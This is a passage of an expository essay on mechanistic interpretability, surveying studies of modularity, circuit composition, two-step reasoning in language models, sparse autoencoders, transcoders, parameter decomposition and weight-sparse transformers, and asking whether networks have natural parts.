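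The three-digit unit satisfies the inversion test, because ablating the subnetwork for *a* + *b* leaves a unit that still passes on *c* correctly. The two subnetworks contribute separately to the answer. But to show that a network adds *a* and *b* first, we would also have to find an internal state that represents their sum.

### Addition learned twice

Csordás and colleagues tested for specialisation by training networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra signal specified which operation to perform. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped less in the middle layers than in the first and last, so the networks were at least partly specialised. When the researchers kept only the addition weights of a feedforward network, which processes its input in one pass, the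 network tended to add even when the signal specified multiplication. A recurrent network tended to give invalid answers instead, which suggests that its two operations were more intertwined.

To test for reuse, they gave networks four numbers and asked for *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate input and output units for each sum. These are the results for the recurrent networks:

| Weights they kept | Accuracy on *a* + *b* | Accuracy on *c* + *d* |
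|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork for *a* + *b* | 100% | 1% |
| Everything else | 2% | 100% |
| Subnetwork for *c* + *d* | 1% | 100% |
| Everything else | 99% | 2% |

Guessing gives 1 per cent, so each subnetwork was useless for the other sum, and the networks had learned addition twice. A network that has to do both sums at once can't avoid this duplication, but it also occurred when the researchers presented one pair of numbers at a time. Feedforward networks, which also received one pair at a time, gave a similar but less clean result. Without the subnetwork for *a* + *b*, they still got 20 per cent of those sums right, and 94 per cent of the others.

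In another experiment, the researchers used images of handwritten digits and shuffled the pixels differently for each new task. A new first layer is enough to undo the shuffling, so the old later layers could still recognise the digits. But the networks mostly used fresh weights in the later layers until they ran out of them. They shared more when the researchers gave old weights a higher starting probability (0.88) than fresh ones (0.27). Designers can rarely use this fix, because they don't usually know which weights a network should reuse.

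Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard because ordinary networks have no separate way to move information. To use one adder for both *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, a network must deliver *c* and *d* in the same form as *a* and *b*, then send the result to a different place. The weights that deliver the numbers also transform them, so the network has to learn a very particular set of weights, and learning addition a second time may be easier.

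They also trained masks for SCAN, which tests networks on instructions such as "jump twice". They first trained networks on a random sample of all the instructions, so that they could handle combinations with "jump". They then trained a mask on examples that contained "jump" only by itself, along with many combinations of other verbs. If a network applies the same rules to every verb, this mask should keep all the weights needed for "jump twice". But the masked networks did much worse than the full networks on combinations with "jump", for both a recurrent network and a transformer. In the recurrent network, the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for JUMP.

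Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned patterns for particular combinations instead of reusable rules. This is plausible, but the mask may partly explain the result. Its penalty favours the smallest subnetwork that handles the examples, and producing JUMP for "jump" alone may take fewer weights than the general rule does. The mask could then have removed part of a rule that the intact network uses.

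### Subtasks in images and sentences

Lepori and colleagues looked for the subtasks of a single task. In one experiment, a network saw four images and had to find the one that broke a rule. One rule was that one shape is inside another and touches it, which gives two subtasks, detecting whether one shape is inside the other and detecting whether they touch. Other rules involved the number of shapes.

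The researchers trained a mask for each subtask, then tested it on images that broke only half of the rule. The subnetwork for "inside" should detect a shape that touches another from the outside, but not one that sits inside another without touching it. After the researchers ablate this subnetwork, the remaining network should do the opposite.

For language, Lepori and colleagues gave BERT-Small four sentences. Three might have a singular subject and verb, while the fourth was ungrammatical, such as "the senator to the side of the parents are young". The subtasks were to detect whether the subject is singular and whether the verb is. The subject was always the second word, so the network might check that word without working out the grammar. They point out that this doesn't matter for their question, which is whether the network keeps the two checks separate.

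In all 16 combinations of network, rule and subtask with reported statistics, the subnetworks did significantly better on their own subtask than on the other one. But after ablation, the difference between the subtasks was significant in only 8.

The ablations matter more than the extraction of subnetworks, because masks could also extract specialised subnetworks from random networks that had never learned the task. Ablating such a subnetwork from a random ResNet50, a convolutional network for images, reduced performance on both subtasks to guessing. In the ablation test, trained language networks differed significantly from random ones on all four subtasks, while trained ResNet50 networks did so on only three of six. They did not differ significantly on either subtask of the inside-and-touching rule.

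Even this comparison may favour the trained networks. For each trained network, the researchers chose the mask settings whose ablations best separated the subtasks on a validation set, then reused those settings for the random networks without tuning them again. The results therefore show that some trained networks can be divided by subtask, but probably overstate how cleanly a typical mask would divide them.

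Repeated masks were more consistent for some subtasks than for others. The researchers measured this in one ResNet50 network by dividing the number of weights that all three masks for a subtask kept by the number that at least one kept. This overlap was at least 96 per cent in every layer for "inside", but between 13 and 52 per cent for "number". The overlap between the subnetworks for the two subtasks was lower still in every layer. The subnetworks were therefore fairly separate, but we can't say exactly which weights the network uses to count the shapes.

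Pretraining on ordinary text made the ablation results for BERT-Small more reliably modular. Pretraining didn't help the image networks, but they were pretrained only on pictures from the three tasks, while BERT-Small had seen a much wider range of text. The results are therefore not a fair comparison between language and vision.

### Joining circuits

If a network has separate parts for simple tasks, we might be able to join them to perform a harder one. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, tried this with a transformer that had learned ten operations on strings of symbols. For the string A B C, *repeat* gives A B C A B C, *reverse* gives C B A, and *echo* gives A B C C. To find the circuit for each operation, they trained a mask over the network's activations rather than its weights. They replaced each activation outside the circuit with its average over examples of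 that operation.

Each circuit closely reproduced the full model's output on its own operation. Most pairs of circuits overlapped by 20 to 30 per cent. The circuit for copying a string was the smallest, and the other circuits contained most of it. This would make sense if the network reused copying in other operations, and the *repeat* circuit could indeed copy strings with 90 per cent accuracy.

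Mondorf and colleagues then joined pairs of circuits by keeping every activation that was in either one. Neither the *repeat* circuit nor the *reverse* circuit could perform *echo* alone, but the joined circuit did so with 78 per cent accuracy. The circuit made by joining *swap*, which exchanges the first and last symbols, with *reverse* reached 33 per cent accuracy on *shift*, which moves the first symbol to the end.

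The network does not compose *echo* by applying *repeat* and *reverse* one after the other, because in either order that turns A B C into C B A C B A, not A B C C. The full network had also learned *echo* during training, and joining two circuits restores more of that network, so it may restore enough of the original mechanism for *echo*. To rule this out, we could add the same number of randomly chosen activations to the *repeat* circuit and see whether it also begins to echo.

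When given a *swap* input, the *copy* circuit still tended to copy. This may be because its missing activations were replaced with averages from copying, which could themselves indicate that the task is to copy. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit's behavior depends partly on the activations it leaves out.

In *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) joined many more circuits. They extracted 39 from HuBERT, a transformer for speech, each of which detects one English vowel or consonant. They wanted to combine these into a system that transcribes syllables made of one consonant and one vowel.

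Combining two circuits by keeping every weight in either one worked badly. Some circuits kept 2 or 3 per cent of the weights and others 15 to 20 per cent, so the denser circuit dominated. Wei and colleagues correct this by scaling the circuits towards the geometric mean of their densities. For densities of 2 and 18 per cent, the mean is 6 per cent, so they multiply the sparse circuit by 3 and the dense one by one third.

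Circuits can also interfere with each other, because a weight that helps to detect one sound may make it harder to detect another. Wei and colleagues therefore go through the network one component (usually a whole weight matrix) at a time, and let two circuits share it only if neither becomes much less accurate. They then join pairs of circuits into groups of four, and so on. A tree records which components each group shares, so smaller groups can keep sharing a component that a larger group can't.

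The finished system uses another circuit to decide whether the consonant or the vowel comes first, then identifies both sounds and puts them in that order. It transcribed 64.8 per cent of syllables correctly, compared with 66.0 per cent when the 39 circuits ran separately. The 66.0 per cent is a ceiling for this way of combining circuits, not a measure of how well the intact HuBERT could transcribe syllables. Of the components, 99.5 per cent were shared by at least some of the sounds, but only 30.3 per cent were shared by all of them.

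CircuitTree shows that dozens of circuits can share most of their components and still work. But Wei and colleagues supplied the step that combines a consonant and a vowel into a syllable, so the result doesn't show that the network composes its own circuits. Showing that would require evidence that one part of the network produces a result that another part uses.

### Two-step questions

The best-known evidence of this kind comes from Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They traced how features inside the model influenced one another and found that it represented Texas before answering Austin. Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* reports that replacing the model's representation of Texas with one of California changed the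 answer to Sacramento. This is much stronger evidence than a mask could provide, because a later part of the model used the new state to find the capital, as a two-step explanation predicts.

The study also gives evidence of reuse. When the researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" and replaced its features for antonyms with features for synonyms, it answered "little" instead of "large", according to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of the work. The same replacement worked in French and Chinese, so the model apparently uses some of the same components for opposites in all three languages.

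But models don't always take the intermediate step. The Llama model that Khandelwal and Pavlick studied often gave a director's birth year with no detectable trace of the director in its activations. They scored each example from 0 to 1 by how strongly the intermediate answer showed up in the activations. In 82 per cent of examples the score was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the model usually seemed to follow one of two methods rather than a mixture.

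The choice of method was related to how the model represents words. Suppose it represents one landmark as (1, 2) and the capital of that landmark's country as (4, 3). The difference is (3, 1). If adding (3, 1) to the other landmarks also gives the right capitals, the model can go straight from landmarks to capitals without identifying the country. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured how well a single such shift fitted each task. The better the fit, the weaker the trace of an intermediate answer (r² = 0.65), and the average across all the models they tested was similar. This is only a correlation, and a good fit may not mean the shift finds the right answer. For example, if all birth years have similar vectors, one shift could land near all of them without identifying the correct one.

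The form of the prompt may matter too. Anthropic's sentence mentions the state, which nearly specifies the intermediate answer the model should find. Khandelwal and Pavlick gave the model ten examples, such as a film followed by a year, and deliberately left out a description of the task to avoid encouraging the model to work in two steps. The two studies are therefore compatible, and even in the Dallas example Anthropic found a direct route to Austin alongside the one through Texas.

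Even when a model finds the intermediate answer, it may do so too late. In 2024, Eden Biran and colleagues found that language models work out the intermediate and final answers in different layers. A transformer runs its layers in order, so if it stores state capitals in an early layer but identifies Texas only in a later one, it can't return to the early layer to retrieve Austin. It needs a second copy of that fact further on, as with the networks that learned addition twice. Biran and colleagues corrected some wrong answers by copying a later internal state back into an earlier layer and letting the model continue from there.

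This may be part of why writing out the steps helps. Once a model has written "Texas", the word enters at the first layer, and the model can use everything it has learned about the state. In Khandelwal and Pavlick's tests, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, which writes such steps before answering, failed in 18 per cent of cases to combine two steps it could do separately. GPT-4o, a model of the same generation that doesn't write such steps first, failed in 49 per cent. OpenAI hasn't published the details of either model, so other differences between them may also have contributed to the gap.

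### Reuse in recurrent networks, robots and monkeys

Networks reuse more components when their tasks have the same inputs and outputs, as expected if moving information around is the main obstacle to reuse. Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026), in *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, trained masks on a network that steers a simulated underwater vehicle towards crabs, shells or other targets. Only about 1.5 per cent of its weights distinguished one task from another, and about 85 per cent of those carried the signal that identifies the target. But the tasks were nearly identical, and the network hadn't learned to steer very well, so this is an easy case for reuse.

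In 2024, Laura Driscoll, Krishna Shenoy and David Sussillo found reuse in recurrent networks that had learned a more varied set of tasks, similar to those Saha and colleagues used. They studied how a network's activity changes over time instead of which weights it depends on, and they call the patterns that recur in several tasks dynamical motifs. One motif is a ring attractor, a ring of states in which the network can stay after the stimulus disappears. Each point on the ring represents a direction, so the network can use the ring to remember where the stimulus was. Tasks that required this kind of memory used the same ring.

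In networks whose units could only have positive activations, clusters of units implemented the motifs, and removing a cluster impaired the tasks that relied on it. Networks that had already learned some motifs could quickly learn a related task by using them in a new way. These networks therefore had both specialisation and reuse, though the reusable part was a pattern of activity and not necessarily a separate set of weights.

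Sina Tafazoli, Timothy Buschman and colleagues at Princeton looked for something similar in monkeys, and published their results in *Nature* in November 2025. The monkeys switched between three tasks, judging an object's shape in one and its colour in the other two. They answered by looking in a particular direction. One colour task used the same directions as the shape task, while the other used different ones. Each task combined a judgement with a set of eye movements, and shared at least one of these with another task.

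The researchers found that the brain represented colour in the same subspace of neural activity in both colour tasks, and that tasks with the same eye movements also shared a subspace for those movements. During each task, information passed from the subspace for that task's judgement to the subspace for its movement. This is what we would expect if the brain built the tasks from reusable parts. However, the researchers only recorded the activity, so the evidence is weaker than in the Dallas experiment. To show that the monkeys used the shared colour subspace, we would have to alter the colour it represents and see whether they look in a different direction in both tasks.

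### When sharing helps and when it interferes

Reusing a part across tasks reduces the training needed, because the part learns from the examples of every task that uses it. But tasks that share a part can interfere with one another.

Suppose two tasks each need a weight, and the ideal value is 2.0 for the first task and 2.2 for the second. Estimating each weight separately from limited data gives an average squared error of 0.04. If the tasks share one weight, set to the average of the two estimates, the error from noise falls by half, to 0.02. But the shared weight is centered on 2.1, which is 0.1 away from both ideals and adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the error. The total is 0.03, so sharing one weight is more accurate than using separate weights.

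If the second ideal is 2.4, the shared weight averages 2.2 and the total error rises to 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06, so separate weights are better. Separate weights are also better if the ideals are 2.0 and 2.2 but more data reduces the error of each estimate to 0.01, because sharing then gives an error of 0.005 + 0.01 = 0.015. Sharing therefore helps most when tasks are similar and data is scarce.

When two subtasks are identical, as in the experiment with *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, sharing a component does not cause interference. The networks that learned addition twice had therefore failed to find the better solution, rather than struck a sensible balance between transfer and interference.

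Interference is worse when a network learns its tasks one after another. If it learns the first task and then trains only on a second task whose ideal weight is 2.4, the shared weight will move from 2.0 to 2.4 and the network will get worse at the first task. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Separate weights prevent it, and so does freezing the old weights, which Csordás and colleagues did in their experiment with shuffled digits.

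Subtasks that share a component are also harder to tell apart by ablation. A search for a double dissociation would therefore find clearer modules in the wasteful network with two adders than in one that used a single adder for both sums.

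## Choosing the parts: neurons, features or parameters

Researchers looking for the parts of a network must first choose what kind of part to look for. Csordás and colleagues masked weights, Mondorf and colleagues masked activations, and Saha and colleagues looked for subspaces. The choice matters because a network may divide cleanly into parts of one kind but look mixed when we divide it into parts of another.

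The parts that appear in a network's design are the easiest to study, but they often don't correspond to separate functions. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, attribute this to networks having too few neurons to give each concept its own. Attention heads can share a function. In the small language model that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one head attends mostly to the previous token (a word or word fragment), but several others do some of the same work. Layers are also poor units, because designers can often flatten a computation from several layers into one or spread it over more. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, conclude that a network's depth is an implementation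 choice.

### More features than dimensions

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) study a toy network with superposition that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. The network has to pass five features through two units and then recover them. After training, the features' directions often point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

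The network's output is ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*), where *x* lists the strengths of the five features, the columns of *W* are their directions, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If each direction has length 1, its dot product is 1 with itself, 0.31 with either neighbour, and −0.81 with either of the other two. When only the first feature is active, with a strength of 1, the entries of *W*ᵀ*Wx* are therefore 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. If every entry of *b* is −0.31, the network outputs 0.69 for the first feature and 0 for the rest.

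This fails if the first and third features are both active. Each gets 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the second feature, which lies between them, gets 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. After we add *b*, only the second feature is above zero, so the network misses both features that are present and outputs one that is absent. Superposition therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

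In the pentagon, the first unit responds to all five features, so silencing it disturbs them all. Linear maps, which revealed hidden modules in Saha and colleagues' networks, don't solve this problem, because two dimensions allow only two independent directions. Removing one feature completely must therefore disturb at least three of the other four.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions from a long list, can find features in superposition because the list may have more directions than the layer has dimensions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard form. For an activation vector *x*, the autoencoder computes

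*f* = σ(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ) and *x̂* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d.

The first equation calculates how active each entry in the list should be, and σ makes most of these values zero. The second adds up the directions of the active entries to give *x̂*, a reconstruction of *x*. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ*S*(*f*),

where the first term is the reconstruction error, *S*(*f*) measures how much the autoencoder relies on many active entries, and λ sets the price of doing so.

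The parts in this kind of explanation are the entries, called latents. Each latent consists of a direction and a rule for when that direction is active, and the latents combine by addition. The explanation leaves out whatever the reconstruction misses, which can be a lot. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced one layer of GPT-4 with the reconstruction from an autoencoder with 16 million latents. The resulting model predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10 per cent of GPT-4's computing power. The autoencoder also doesn't show how the network computes one layer's features from those of the layer before.

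### Ten colours and ten shapes

Two dictionaries of features can both reconstruct a network's activations perfectly and still divide them into different parts. Suppose a network sees objects in ten colours and ten shapes, and represents a blue square by adding a direction for blue to a direction for square. One dictionary could list the ten colours and ten shapes and use two features for each object, while another could list all 100 combinations and use only one. Both reconstruct every activation exactly, because the direction for "blue square" in the second dictionary is the sum of the directions for "blue" and "square" in the first.

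If the penalty is λ for each active feature and μ for each dictionary entry, the total per object is 2λ + 20μ with the 20 separate features and λ + 100μ with the 100 combined features. The combined features have the lower total when λ is more than 80 times μ. A sparse autoencoder's training penalises only active features, since researchers fix the size of the dictionary in advance. Training will therefore favour the combinations if researchers allow 100 latents, but if they allow only 20, the autoencoder has to learn the colours and shapes separately.

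The combined features have an advantage because the comparison counts features instead of information. Picking one of 100 combinations of colour and shape takes about 6.6 bits, the same as picking one of ten colours and one of ten shapes separately, at about 3.3 bits each.

The rest of the network may give us a better reason to choose between the two dictionaries. If the next layer sorts objects by colour, we can describe it with ten rules using separate features, but need 100 using combinations. Separate features can also describe a purple triangle even if we never saw one while building the dictionary. But if the network has memorised an unrelated fact about each combination, we need 100 rules with either dictionary.

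Leask and colleagues examined whether larger autoencoders form such combinations in real language models. They call a set of parts canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no part divides into smaller ones. Researchers had hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find a canonical set.

To test for completeness, they trained autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2 small, and added latents from larger autoencoders to smaller ones. They compared latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. Latents whose similarity to everything in the smaller autoencoder was below 0.7 tended to improve its reconstructions, so it had been missing some information. Latents with higher similarity tended to make the reconstructions worse because they duplicated information already in the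 smaller autoencoder. The researchers had to remove the similar latents from the smaller autoencoder when they added these.

One way to test whether an autoencoder's latents are atomic is to train a second autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on their directions. In one experiment, the meta-SAE broke a latent for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Many of these parts resembled latents from smaller autoencoders, as we would expect if large autoencoders combine features so that fewer latents are active.

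This shows that making the autoencoder larger is not a reliable way to reach atomic parts. The network may still have a unit for Einstein. "Famous German scientist" also describes Max Planck, so a model that correctly answers questions about both men must distinguish them somehow. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical parts exist, and recommend trying several dictionary sizes to see which suits the task.

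### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates a step of the network's computation. It receives the input to a feedforward block, which processes each position separately, and learns to predict the block's output using a few active latents. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of several later ones.

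Researchers can then draw an attribution graph for a particular input. Its nodes are the active latents, and its arrows show how strongly each latent influenced the others and the answer. The parts combine through a chain of influences, as in the experiment where a model used Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin.

A transcoder is a different network from the one it imitates, usually with far more units. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, it can therefore produce the right outputs by computations the original network could not perform. They also found extensive feature splitting. When they compared a transcoder with about 4,000 latents to one with about 32,000, 57 per cent of the smaller transcoder's latents had more than one close match in the larger one.

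An attribution graph also doesn't specify the operation at each node. We might measure an arrow's strength by multiplying the effect of a small change in the earlier value by the value itself. If *a* and *b* are both 2, their arrows then have a strength of 2 whether the next node computes *a* + *b* or *a* × *b* / 2. To calculate the node's value, we have to go back to the original network.

The effect of a small change can also be a poor guide to the effect of a large one. An attention head uses a function called softmax to turn its scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. If two tokens have scores of 10 and 0, the first gets 99.995 per cent of the attention. Extrapolating from the effect of a small change, we would expect lowering the first token's score to 0 to reduce its share by about 0.05 percentage points, but its share would fall to 50 per cent.

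### Components of the weights

Features result from the computations that a network's weights perform, so Braun and colleagues proposed decomposing the weights directly. They treat all of a network's weights as one vector and write it as a sum of vectors of the same dimension, called parameter components. A component can include weights from several neurons, attention heads or layers.

The layer whose units hold *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* has a simple decomposition of this kind:

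| | Weights of first unit | Weights of second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 1 on *a*, 1 on *b* | 1 on *a*, −1 on *b* |
| Component for *a* | 1 on *a*, 0 on *b* | 1 on *a*, 0 on *b* |
| Component for *b* | 0 on *a*, 1 on *b* | 0 on *a*, −1 on *b* |

When *b* is zero, we can remove its component without changing anything. Each component is a rank-one matrix, so it reads a single direction in the input and writes to a single direction in the output.

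Braun and colleagues demand three things of a decomposition:

1. Faithfulness: the components add up to the network's original weights.
2. Minimality: the network needs as few components as possible for any one input.
3. Simplicity: each component involves as little machinery as possible, measured by how many layers it spans and the ranks of its matrices.

Faithfulness in this sense only requires the vectors to have the right sum, so a faithful decomposition may not match what the network computes. Neither of the other two demands is enough on its own either. Treating the whole network as a single component is faithful and minimal but not simple, while treating every weight as its own component is faithful and simple but not minimal.

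Their method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, turns these demands into a training objective. For each input, it estimates how much each component affects the output, keeps the *k* most important ones and runs the network with only those. Training reduces the sum of three terms: the difference between the original weights and the sum of the components, the difference between the original output and the output with *k* components, and a penalty that grows with the rank of the active components.

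Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy networks whose parts they already knew. In the network that compresses five features into two units, it found one component per feature. The components had an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the correct weights but were about 11 per cent too small. Standard matrix factorisation methods could find only two components here, because the weight matrix has rank two. In another network, where 50 neurons computed 100 functions, the method found a component for each function, though some components also computed part of another function.

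The method uses a lot of memory, because every component takes as much as the whole network. Researchers also have to choose *k*, although they rarely know in advance how many parts an input needs. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed both problems. It divides each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which researchers can later group into larger components, and trains a function to predict how important each subcomponent is for a given input.

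This importance, *g*, runs from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its *g* and 1. A subcomponent with *g* = 1 therefore stays intact, while one with *g* = 0 may shrink by any amount or disappear. The objective is

*L* = *L*_faithfulness + β₁*L*_random + β₂*L*_layer + β₃Σ|*g*|ᵖ.

Here *L*_random is the change in the output when the method shrinks subcomponents throughout the network, and *L*_layer is the change when it does so in one layer at a time. The last term is a penalty that pushes every importance value towards zero. The positive number *p* sets the shape of this penalty, and the β values set the relative weight of the terms.

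Random shrinking matters because parts can cancel each other out. If one subcomponent adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both doesn't change the output. But shrinking them by different amounts does, so the method has to count both as important. The masks that Csordás and Lepori and their colleagues trained were not tested this way, since they only had to pick out one subnetwork that worked.

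### Decomposing a language model

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition recovered the known parts of several toy networks, including some on which the earlier method had failed. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied a stricter version, called VPD, to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. VPD shrinks unimportant subcomponents at random, but it also searches for the combination of reductions that most disrupts the model's output and trains the decomposition to withstand it. It also penalises subcomponents that are important for many inputs, since these may combine several unrelated functions.

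The extra strictness rules out decompositions that are only lookup tables. A decomposition could have a separate component for every input in the training data, each built to give the right output for that input alone, plus one more component to make the total equal the original weights. It would be faithful and need only one component for any given input, but it would be like the lists of cases that Zadrozny used to make any language compositional. VPD rules it out because switching on the components for other inputs would spoil the output.

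VPD divided the model's 24 main weight matrices into 9,972 active subcomponents, of which about 205 were important for any one token. The table below shows how well the model predicted text with different subcomponents in place. The last column gives the share of its original training the model needed to reach the same error.

| Subcomponents in use | Prediction error | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
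| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, with the rest shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Important ones only | 2.94 | 12% |

The model does better with the supposedly unimportant subcomponents at random strengths than without them, so together they still contribute something. The worst combinations of removals are much more harmful. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for these combinations and measured how much they changed the model's predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical predictions. They found a divergence of 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. They argue that perfect robustness would be too much to ask, because an adversary can add up tiny effects from parts that hardly matter in practice, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

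The subcomponents do make some attention behaviour easier to understand. One responds to forms of "to be" when the model computes queries, and another to words such as "it" and "there" when the model computes keys. Together they help the model connect the two words in phrases such as "there is". Like most of the attention subcomponents, they are spread over several heads.

VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the model always used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them (counted slightly differently from above). Only 2.7 per cent of the subcomponents in the smallest decomposition had more than one close match in the largest.

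To test whether they understood a part well enough to change it, the researchers edited a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon. They made it write to the direction for the letter "o", and the model then completed emoticons as surprised faces. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects, and the researchers acknowledge that they picked an unusually convenient case.

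Although the subcomponents in this method sum exactly to the network's weights, their effects on its output don't simply add up, because the network applies nonlinear functions to the combined effect of many subcomponents between the weight matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study how subcomponents interact in these nonlinear steps. They trace influences with attribution graphs, so their explanations have the same gaps as those based on transcoders.

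### Networks with few connections

Another approach is to train networks whose neurons make better parts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

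The parts in their explanations are single neurons and channels (individual numbers that the network reads or writes), and the remaining weights connect them. To find the circuit for a task, the researchers froze as many parts as possible at their average activations while keeping the error below a limit. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit badly damaged performance on its task.

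One circuit closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. Its main components have 41 connections in total, including those to the rest of the network, which is few enough to list.

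Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. If the threshold were 0.1, two opening brackets among 10 tokens would average 0.2 and pass, but two among 40 would average 0.05 and fail. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that long lists would cause the model to make mistakes, and they did. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the researchers used the parts to predict a mistake they had not been looking for. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability.

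*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

Sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They don't expect sparse models to match the most capable models. We can also understand a sparse model without understanding how a dense one works. To connect the two, the researchers trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back, so that a computation can begin in one model and finish in the other. Their results with bridges are still preliminary.

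### Why the function does not fix the parts

We might hope to settle the choice of parts by studying a network's function closely enough. A network with two linear layers shows why this can't work. If the first layer multiplies its input by a matrix *B* and the second multiplies the result by *A*, the network computes *AB*. For any invertible matrix *R*,

*AB* = (*AR*)(*R*⁻¹*B*),

because *R* and *R*⁻¹ cancel. We can therefore replace the first layer with *R*⁻¹*B* and the second with *AR* without changing the output for any input.

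For example, suppose two networks each receive *a* and *b* and compute 2*a* + *b*. The first network's middle layer holds *a* and *b*, which its last layer multiplies by 2 and 1 and then adds. The second network's middle layer holds *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, which its last layer multiplies by 1.5 and 0.5 and then adds. If *a* is 4 and *b* is 2, the first network computes 2 × 4 + 2 = 10, and the second computes 1.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 10. Infinitely many other choices of *R* are possible, each with a different middle layer.

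We can find out which of these networks we have by recording the activations, but the recordings don't determine which directions to treat as parts. If the middle layer holds 6 and 2, we can describe it as containing a sum and a difference, or 4 and 2 along two other directions.

Nonlinear rules remove some of this freedom. If *a* is 1 and *b* is −2, replacing negative numbers with zero gives 1 and 0. If we instead apply the rule to their sum, *a* + *b* = −1, and their difference, *a* − *b* = 3, we get 0 and 3, from which the next layer would recover 1.5 and −1.5. We can't mix the units of such a layer without changing the function, so the units have a special status, even if they are polysemantic. But transformers also pass vectors between layers, and later components read these vectors through their weights. We can rotate the coordinates of these vectors if we change the weights to match.

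Gauderis and colleagues propose using this freedom to restructure a network into simpler parts without changing its function, then choosing the most concise explanation among those that are faithful enough. Conciseness is therefore an additional criterion that we can't derive from the function.

### Are there natural joints?

Braun and colleagues think that a good decomposition should reveal structure that is already there. They consider a neuron-by-neuron description accurate, but think it fails to divide the network into its natural parts. The best evidence for their view is that decomposing toy networks according to their three demands recovered the known parts, even though the demands contain no information about those parts. This result would be surprising if the parts depended only on how we chose to describe the network.

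However, the toy tasks consisted of independent functions, so the networks were likely to divide clearly into parts, which may not be true of language models. When Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed their language model again from a different random start, the average subcomponent had a cosine similarity of 0.28 to its best match in the other decomposition. This is well above the 0.01 they found for untrained subcomponents, but far below the 1 of a perfect match. They suspect there may be a whole space of equally good decompositions.

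Someone who believes that networks have natural parts could reply that training failed to find the best decomposition. We could test this by checking whether the decompositions that best satisfy the objective resemble one another, as they should if there is a single right answer. But a method can give consistent results without finding natural parts. Per-layer transcoders with their usual training had a similarity of 0.81 between runs, yet they also suffer from feature splitting.

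The opposing view is the explanatory pluralism of Williams and colleagues, who judge a decomposition by how useful it is for a given purpose. The strongest reason for this view is that a part can be ideal for one question and useless for another. For example, we need a feature for blue to change how a model treats all blue things, but if we want to find out whether it recognises a company's blue square logo, a feature for that particular square may be more useful.

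But a description can be useful for some purpose and still be false. The decomposition with one component for each input would be all we needed if we only wanted to predict the network's outputs for those inputs, yet it would be wrong about what happens when several components are active. Pluralists can accept this, since they ask that explanations support interventions. It means, though, that we can use usefulness to choose only among descriptions that have already passed some test of accuracy.

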